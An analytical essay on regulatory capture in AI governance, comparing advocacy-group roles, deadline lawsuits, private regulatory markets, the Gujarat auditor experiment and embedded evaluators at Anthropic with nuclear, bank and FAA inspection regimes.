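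A more likely problem in AI is a group that always demands the strictest option. Its leaders may raise more donations by losing a public fight than by reaching an agreement. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that excluding the group makes this worse. In the game above, a group that cannot tell whether a developer is open or evasive does better by demanding strictness in either case. A group with full information can reserve strictness for evasive developers, and it has achievements to show its members. If it still sues an honest developer, it has to convince a judge.

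Ayres and Braithwaite have some evidence that powerful groups become more moderate. Swedish and Australian trade union federations had considerable influence and usually preferred cooperation to confrontation. But Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which is far less than taking part in decisions, and that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Their reply is reasonable, but their main claim still lacks a direct test.

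Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a group with demands beyond the law can bring the outcome closer to the law. Suppose the law requires a 60-day test and the regulator wants to enforce it, but a developer asks for 20 days and they compromise on 40. If an equally powerful group asks for 100 days, the midpoint between the group and the developer is 60, the legal requirement. If the group asks for 180 days, the midpoint is 100, which is further from the requirement than 40 was. Ayres and Braithwaite consider such extreme demands very unlikely, and they doubt that a group would match an industry's power. In AI, some campaigners want an indefinite pause, so the assumption that extreme demands are unlikely does not always hold.

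In the simplest version of the proposal, the state or a council of public interest groups picks one group for each subject, so an administration that disliked the safety movement could pick one of the movement's opponents. Ayres and Braithwaite would also exclude groups that are not democratically organised. Many AI safety organisations answer to a board and a few donors, and have no voting members who could replace their leaders. Such an organisation might have to change how it governs itself to qualify.

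Secrecy is another obstacle, because members cannot hold their representatives to account without information. The regulator could publish its results and reasons, and show the dangerous details only to representatives with security clearance.

Workplace safety offers a way around part of this problem. By the early 1990s, most Australian states had moved toward letting elected union representatives accompany inspectors, read their reports and take enforcement action. Employees of AI developers could elect similar representatives. These employees already know the systems and have access to many of the secrets, and 1,300 of them signed the open letter in July 2026. But the representatives' jobs and shares would depend on the developer, so they could not replace an outside group.

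### What happened when environmental groups sued?

American environmental law contains a limited version of the right to act. Under seven major laws, including the Clean Air Act, anyone can sue the EPA for missing a legal deadline, such as the deadline for reviewing a pollution standard. The EPA often settles by agreeing to a new date.

Critics call this "sue and settle" and see it as capture by environmentalists. In an article published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Yeatman (2014) writes that the EPA has far more deadlines than it can meet and that national environmental groups file nearly all the lawsuits over them. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-80*, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, complained of a "sue-and-settle process that overwhelms regulatory agencies". In 2013 Scott Pruitt, then Oklahoma's attorney general, and 11 counterparts sued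 the EPA, claiming it encouraged certain groups to bring such cases. A federal judge quickly dismissed the suit, according to High Country News.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, investigated the charge. Its *Environmental Litigation* (2014) covers the 32 major rules the EPA issued between the end of May 2008 and the start of June 2013. Nine of them followed settlements of suits over missed deadlines, and none of those settlements specified the content of a rule. The settlements came between ten months and more than 23 years after the original deadlines. The public could comment on each draft settlement, but none drew more than 19 comments.

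EPA officials told GAO that the suits affected the timing and order of rules but not which rules the agency issued. This is fairly good evidence that the groups did not write the rules, but weaker evidence that they had little influence, partly because the EPA itself identified the rules that followed settlements and described the suits' effects.

The order in which an agency does its work also matters when it is far behind. By October 2014 the EPA had completed 28 reviews of its standards for toxic air pollution, 27 of them after lawsuits over missed deadlines, and another 57 were overdue. A group that sued could get its preferred review done ahead of others. As Yeatman says, this takes some control over priorities away from the agency, but it also made the EPA do reviews that Congress had ordered and the agency was neglecting.

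Companies can sue an agency too. The Center for Biological Diversity's *GAO Senate Testimony, Report Debunk Republican Criticism of Environmental Lawsuits* (2015) says that trade and industry groups file 50% more lawsuits against the EPA than conservation groups do. The Center is an environmental group that often sues the government, so it has an interest in the comparison. The figure also covers all kinds of lawsuits, not only those over deadlines.

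An AI law could make limited use of deadline suits. If it required the regulator to update its list of dangerous capabilities every year, advocates could sue over a late update but not over what the list contained. The law would have to state the duty and the date precisely for a court to enforce them. It should also give the regulator enough money to meet its deadlines. Otherwise, the groups with the most lawyers will set its priorities by choosing which missed deadlines to sue over.

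### How do the choices compare?

The table shows how each choice would probably change the influence of developers, advocates and elected officials.

| Design choice | Developers | Advocates | Elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mandate for safety alone | Weaker, as officials need not promote sales | Stronger, as accidents attract more blame than delay | Weaker when they want growth or revenue |
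| Fees at a rate set by law | Weaker if they cannot leave or bargain over the rate | Weaker, as the regulator needs less donated help | Weaker, as they cannot cut the budget as easily |
| Fixed terms, where the law allows | Weaker if their route is through the president | Stronger if their allies make the first appointments | Weaker between appointments |
| A supermajority vote | Stronger if models are legal until blocked | Stronger if models need approval | Weaker for the party in power |
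| Higher pay | Slightly weaker | Weaker, as more people from outside the movement apply | Little change |
| Bans on shares and cooling-off periods | Weaker | Stronger if the rules deter mainly developers' staff | Stronger if they can grant waivers |
| Fixed rules in place of broad standards | Stronger in drafting, weaker afterwards | Stronger in court, if the rules set clear duties | Weaker after the law passes |
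| Approval before release | Weaker, especially small companies | Stronger, as delay works in their favour | Stronger, as they can hold up a company they dislike |
| A seat and a right to sue for outside groups | Weaker, as they must win over more people | Stronger, especially the group with the seat | Stronger if they choose the group, otherwise weaker |
| Lawsuits over missed deadlines | Weaker when they benefit from inaction | Stronger on timing, little change on content | Weaker, as they cannot quietly ignore the law |

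## Do private auditors and embedded evaluators avoid the problem?

Those design choices are mostly meant for a system in which public officials inspect developers. A government could instead leave much of this work to private organisations, which can pay higher salaries than an agency and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. But if developers choose and pay their own private auditors, the developers could have more influence over them than over any public agency.

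### Private regulators that compete

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wanted from AI companies and license private regulators to make sure the companies achieved them. Every company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. According to *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), the private regulators might also be able to fine companies or revoke their licences. The regulators would compete for clients, which should encourage them to find better ways to test AI systems. Clark later co-founded Anthropic and Hadfield was advising OpenAI, so both had ties to companies that such a market would regulate.

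*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would make the arrangement voluntary. Developers could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that they met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The protection would not cover breaches of civil rights or consumer protection law.

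Dean Ball, who wrote the framework, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. His best example is that several laws and proposals tried to identify the most advanced models by fixed thresholds, many of which would have missed the "reasoning" models developers built later. Those models get much of their ability from extra training at a late stage. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because small companies will soon be able to build models like today's most advanced one. Ball would regulate whole companies instead of single models and let several private bodies try different methods, so that legislators wouldn't have to rely on just one.

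This is a good argument for flexible rules, but a public agency could also regulate whole companies and revise its methods every year. Ball's other worry, that officials defer to companies' expertise, applies at least as much to a private body, which would need the same information from developers and probably their fees.

Because certification is voluntary, there is also a limit to how strict the standard can be. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages for customers' misuse, and a certificate would protect it from those claims. It will seek the certificate if certification costs $10 million a year but not if it costs $60 million, unless customers or investors also value the certificate. A private body that wants clients therefore has to keep the cost of meeting its standard below what the certificate is worth to them. Some victims also lose the right to sue the developer,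 so the public gains only if the standard prevents more harm than the lawsuits would have prevented or compensated.

### Would developers pick the most lenient auditor?

The main objection to both proposals is that developers would choose the least demanding private regulator. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to a rival if they expected a low rating. The agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that later failed.

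Competition could therefore produce better tests or weaker ones, depending on what clients want. A developer that fears an accident may want a demanding auditor to find flaws before its customers do, while one that mainly wants legal protection would prefer a certificate that is cheap and easy to get.

The usual remedy is for the government to watch the private regulators and revoke the licences of careless ones. If clients also lost their legal protection when their regulator lost its licence, they would have a reason to avoid lax regulators. The threat of revocation is less convincing when only two or three regulators are licensed. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another large auditor three years after Arthur Andersen collapsed.

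### How should a government pay private regulators?

Bova and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how payment affects private regulators. The model has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators, which gradually copy whatever earns others more. Companies race in pairs to release a new kind of AI. A company that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. A regulator can spend money on good tests, which sometimes catch an unsafe company, or save the money and catch nobody. An unsafe company that gets caught has to slow down. Companies see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave.

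An example with invented figures shows when safe conduct spreads. The prize for winning the race is 100 points. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% risk of disaster. For simplicity, precautions cost nothing and a company caught skipping them earns nothing. Finishing earlier earns more points in the model, so an unsafe company racing a safe one can expect 100 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 75 points if nobody inspects it.

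| Company and its rival | No inspection | Regulator catches a third of unsafe companies | Regulator catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 75 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 37.5 | 33 | 28 |

Without inspection, each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe. When the regulator catches a third of unsafe companies, the two choices earn the same. Above that rate, being safe earns more and safe conduct spreads, so a regulator can change companies' behaviour without catching every offender.

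Whether regulators pay for good tests depends on how the government rewards regulators. Suppose good testing costs a regulator $1 million per client and the government offers $3 million. A good regulator's clients become safe because they expect it to catch them if they are unsafe, while a bad regulator's clients stay unsafe.

| What the government pays for | Good regulator's profit | Bad regulator's profit |
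|---|---|---|
| Every client | $2 million | $3 million |
| Catching an unsafe client | −$1 million | $0 |
| Every client, unless the regulator missed unsafe conduct | $2 million | $0 |

Paying regulators $3 million for every client rewards them for spending less on tests. If they are paid only for catching offenders, a good regulator earns nothing, because it deters its clients from breaking the rules. Bova and colleagues call payments for catching offenders "bounty incentives" and warn that they destabilise the market. They recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have detected.

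For vigilant incentives to work, the government has to find out what a regulator missed. A bad regulator keeps its $3 million whenever the government fails to discover such a failure. In the example, good testing pays better only if the government discovers more than a third of the failures. That may be difficult in AI, where a flaw could stay hidden for years or be discovered only when it causes a disaster. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need a strong ability to monitor the market itself, so it would still have to hire experts even if it used private regulators.

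They also advise against paying too generously, because regulators might then slow companies down even when the risks are low. With that caveat, they find that regulatory markets balance safety against excessive regulation better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. But their calculations assume that companies are matched with regulators and can't choose their own. The result therefore lends support to paying private regulators for vigilance, but not to letting developers choose them.

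### What happened when factories couldn't choose their auditors?

The best evidence on how to choose auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013. State rules required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors.

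The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, which changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee
- other technicians remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

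The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Many false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often wrote down whatever number would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Plants reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

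The experiment shows that the new system worked as a whole, but not which part of it mattered most. The fixed fee was also higher than most plants had been paying, so some auditors may have become more accurate because they could afford to take real measurements.

### Would the same system work for AI?

Random assignment could work even with few auditors. Suppose an agency randomly assigns one of four auditors to each of five developers every year. A developer would have a one in four chance of getting the same auditor the next year, but it couldn't raise that chance to reward a lenient report. The auditor might still hope for a job or other paid work from the developer, so the agency would have to limit both.

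A bigger difficulty is that AI auditors specialise. A group that knows biology can't simply take over a test of a model's hacking skills, so an agency might have only one qualified auditor for some tests. Auditors would also learn the secrets of several competing developers if they changed clients often.

Rechecking the results would be harder still. A technician can measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers, but there is no similar measurement for checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Two careful evaluators could disagree about the same model without either having done anything wrong.

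In a small field, the second evaluator may also know the first one well. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member and former chief operating officer was a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. An agency that hired Transluce to recheck METR's work would need to ask about such links.

The Gujarat regulator had hundreds of plants to compare, so it could easily see when readings clustered just below the limit. An agency overseeing five developers could not detect bias from averages. It could instead put a known flaw in a test model and see which evaluators found it. This would measure an evaluator's skill and honesty directly, though evaluators might try harder if they suspected a check.

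Paying auditors from a common pool seems the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, and cites the collapse of Enron as a warning about auditors' financial dependence on their clients. A shared fund would stop an auditor from losing money when it criticised a developer. But developers could still threaten to leave together if contributions were voluntary, and could favour evaluators who suited all of them if they controlled the fund's board.

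### What has Anthropic agreed to?

METR's early arrangements with developers were much weaker than an auditor's. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its earlier work as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments about access.

That changed on 15 October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture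 because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR may publicly object to a removal but may not reveal what was removed. METR also promised to describe the limits on its access in its report, according to a later version of the Reuters story.

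The company's other evaluators have weaker terms.

| Evaluator | Work | Who pays | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit | Broad assessment of risks and practices | METR, from donations | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Reuters doesn't say | Needs Anthropic's approval |
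| Accenture, a consulting company | Model evaluations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, tests of safeguards | Anthropic | More limited than METR's |

Because SecureBio needs approval to publish, readers can't tell whether a published review is complete. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. If Anthropic published its criteria for that decision in advance, outsiders could check that it wasn't rewarding favorable reviews.

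Bargaining seems to have improved the terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Public attention probably gave METR some leverage, which it may not have when it renegotiates in a year with less attention.

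### Who should pay the evaluators?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious way for a developer to influence it. But it depends on donors instead, and critics also question those donors' ties to Anthropic.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Recent commitments to METR total about $71 million. If the plans go ahead, a developer's money could soon fund more evaluation than philanthropy does.

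AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic itself said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It chose to pay Accenture directly because it considered the work urgent. Urgency is a reasonable excuse for the first contract, but it would be less convincing if Anthropic were still paying in five years and had done nothing to set up a common fund.

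On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". It appears to be the open letter that Bak-Coleman attributes to the AI Evaluator Forum. According to AFP, the letter asked that an evaluator meet at least three conditions:

- no frontier AI company owns or governs it
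- it has no other significant commercial business with those companies
- it accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds

Accenture does not clearly meet the condition about other business. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses and governments adopt AI, so it might lose work if its report frightened customers away from Claude.

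Accenture's size gives it some protection against depending on Anthropic. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A nonprofit with a budget of $10 million would depend far more on a $2 million contract. But the people who do the work are at Faculty, a much smaller part of Accenture, and their jobs could depend on Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that Accenture can also work for other developers, which should make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic over time.

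The two evaluators therefore have different weaknesses, since METR is close to the safety movement and Accenture does business with the developer. If a government certified only evaluators without commercial ties to developers, it would mostly get organisations that the movement's donors support. If it excluded those too, few evaluators with the necessary skills might remain. Using both kinds and comparing their findings would probably be better than treating either as neutral, as long as a public body or a fund outside both camps decides who examines what.

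### Will employees talk to evaluators?

An embedded evaluator can learn a great deal from staff, but only if staff feel safe talking to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 and said they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to embedding outside assessors.

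Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell which account is right, because the messages that would settle it are probably confidential. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to do so. A developer could reduce that fear by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator and letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that involves such a conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, Clubic reports.

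### What do the states and Congress propose?

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2027, and how honest those audits are will depend partly on who picks the auditor. If developers pick and pay their own auditors, Illinois will have the system that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat, although AI auditors may worry more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did.

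Under California's AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it in 2025, auditors of AI systems would enrol with a state agency, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to the state. A public register would make it harder for careless auditors to hide their record from new clients. It would do less to stop an auditor who followed the rules but always interpreted doubtful results in the client's favour.

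SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, closely resembled Ball's framework. The Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have volunteered for certification in return for a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, supported the idea. That version would have let the Attorney General revoke a body's licence if the body lost its independence from the AI industry, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

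The last of these grounds resembles vigilant incentives, since it would punish a body for missing a danger. But even a careful body can be unlucky. One that certifies 50 models, each with a 1% chance of causing significant harm despite excellent tests, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one such accident (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). An Attorney General who revoked licences automatically would drive out good bodies along with bad ones, so she would need discretion, which lobbyists on both sides could try to influence.

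The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would have outside experts judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and eventually attract insurers. Insurers could help make audits strict, because they lose money when they trust lax ones. They would be less useful against the worst disasters. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a $10 billion accident and a $100 billion one.

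### Are embedded evaluators like nuclear or bank inspectors?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and Bak-Coleman thinks the idea also borrows from the inspectors who work at nuclear power stations. Both bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors belong to public agencies with legal powers that METR does not have.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power station. It limits how long an inspector may stay at one site so that she doesn't grow too close to the people she watches. The station's owner can't dismiss her. If she finds a serious danger, she reports it to her superiors, who can order the reactor to shut down.

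An agency that has the power may not use it. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so workers could check for cracks, but the commission let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision to wait.

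Bank examiners also work for the government. Dozens of them may monitor one of the largest American banks throughout the year. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove its executives. The bank can't fire an examiner, but her own agency can. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, who had examined Goldman Sachs for seven months. She claimed her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied it, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

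Boeing is the most worrying comparison. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this, and it paid them, although they were supposed to represent the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. A House committee found that several of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about this worrying result and had not told the agency. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees and prohibited companies from interfering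 with them.

Even then, the FAA kept the power to take a product out of service, which no embedded evaluator has. It grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and did not let it carry passengers in the United States again until late 2020.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who can remove the inspector | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspector | The NRC | The NRC | The NRC |
| Bank examiner | The bank's regulator | The bank's regulator | The bank's regulator |
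| Boeing employee acting for the FAA | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA | The FAA or Boeing |
| METR employee at Anthropic | METR | METR, or Anthropic by ending access | Anthropic |
| Accenture employee at Anthropic | Accenture, with money from Anthropic | Accenture, or Anthropic by ending the contract | Anthropic |

A METR evaluator is better placed than the Boeing employees in one way, because Anthropic doesn't decide her salary or promotion. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also says that METR's staff have social ties to Anthropic that would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors. He wrote this a month before METR got its new terms, which gave it more freedom to publish but no power to stop anything.

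The small number of evaluators is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators, but thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, so it may gain from demand for larger audits, but the concern is plausible. If Anthropic produced 600 relevant documents a week and each took 30 minutes to read, six people dividing the work would each need 50 hours a week for reading, leaving no time for tests.

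METR has one advantage over American bank regulators, who usually have to keep their examination reports secret, because it can tell the public what it finds. A damaging report could drive customers away or prompt the European Commission, which can restrict a model in the EU, to act. Publication is METR's only real sanction, so redaction rules matter much more to it than they would to an inspector who could shut down a reactor.

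A legislature could combine embedded evaluators with public powers. For example, it could require developers to admit evaluators assigned by an agency, forbid developers to remove them without the agency's consent, and let evaluators refer urgent dangers to officials who could stop a release for 14 days. Developers could then no longer choose friendly evaluators or threaten to remove critical ones. But the agency would control who was assigned and removed, so developers, advocates and politicians would have more reason to try to influence it.
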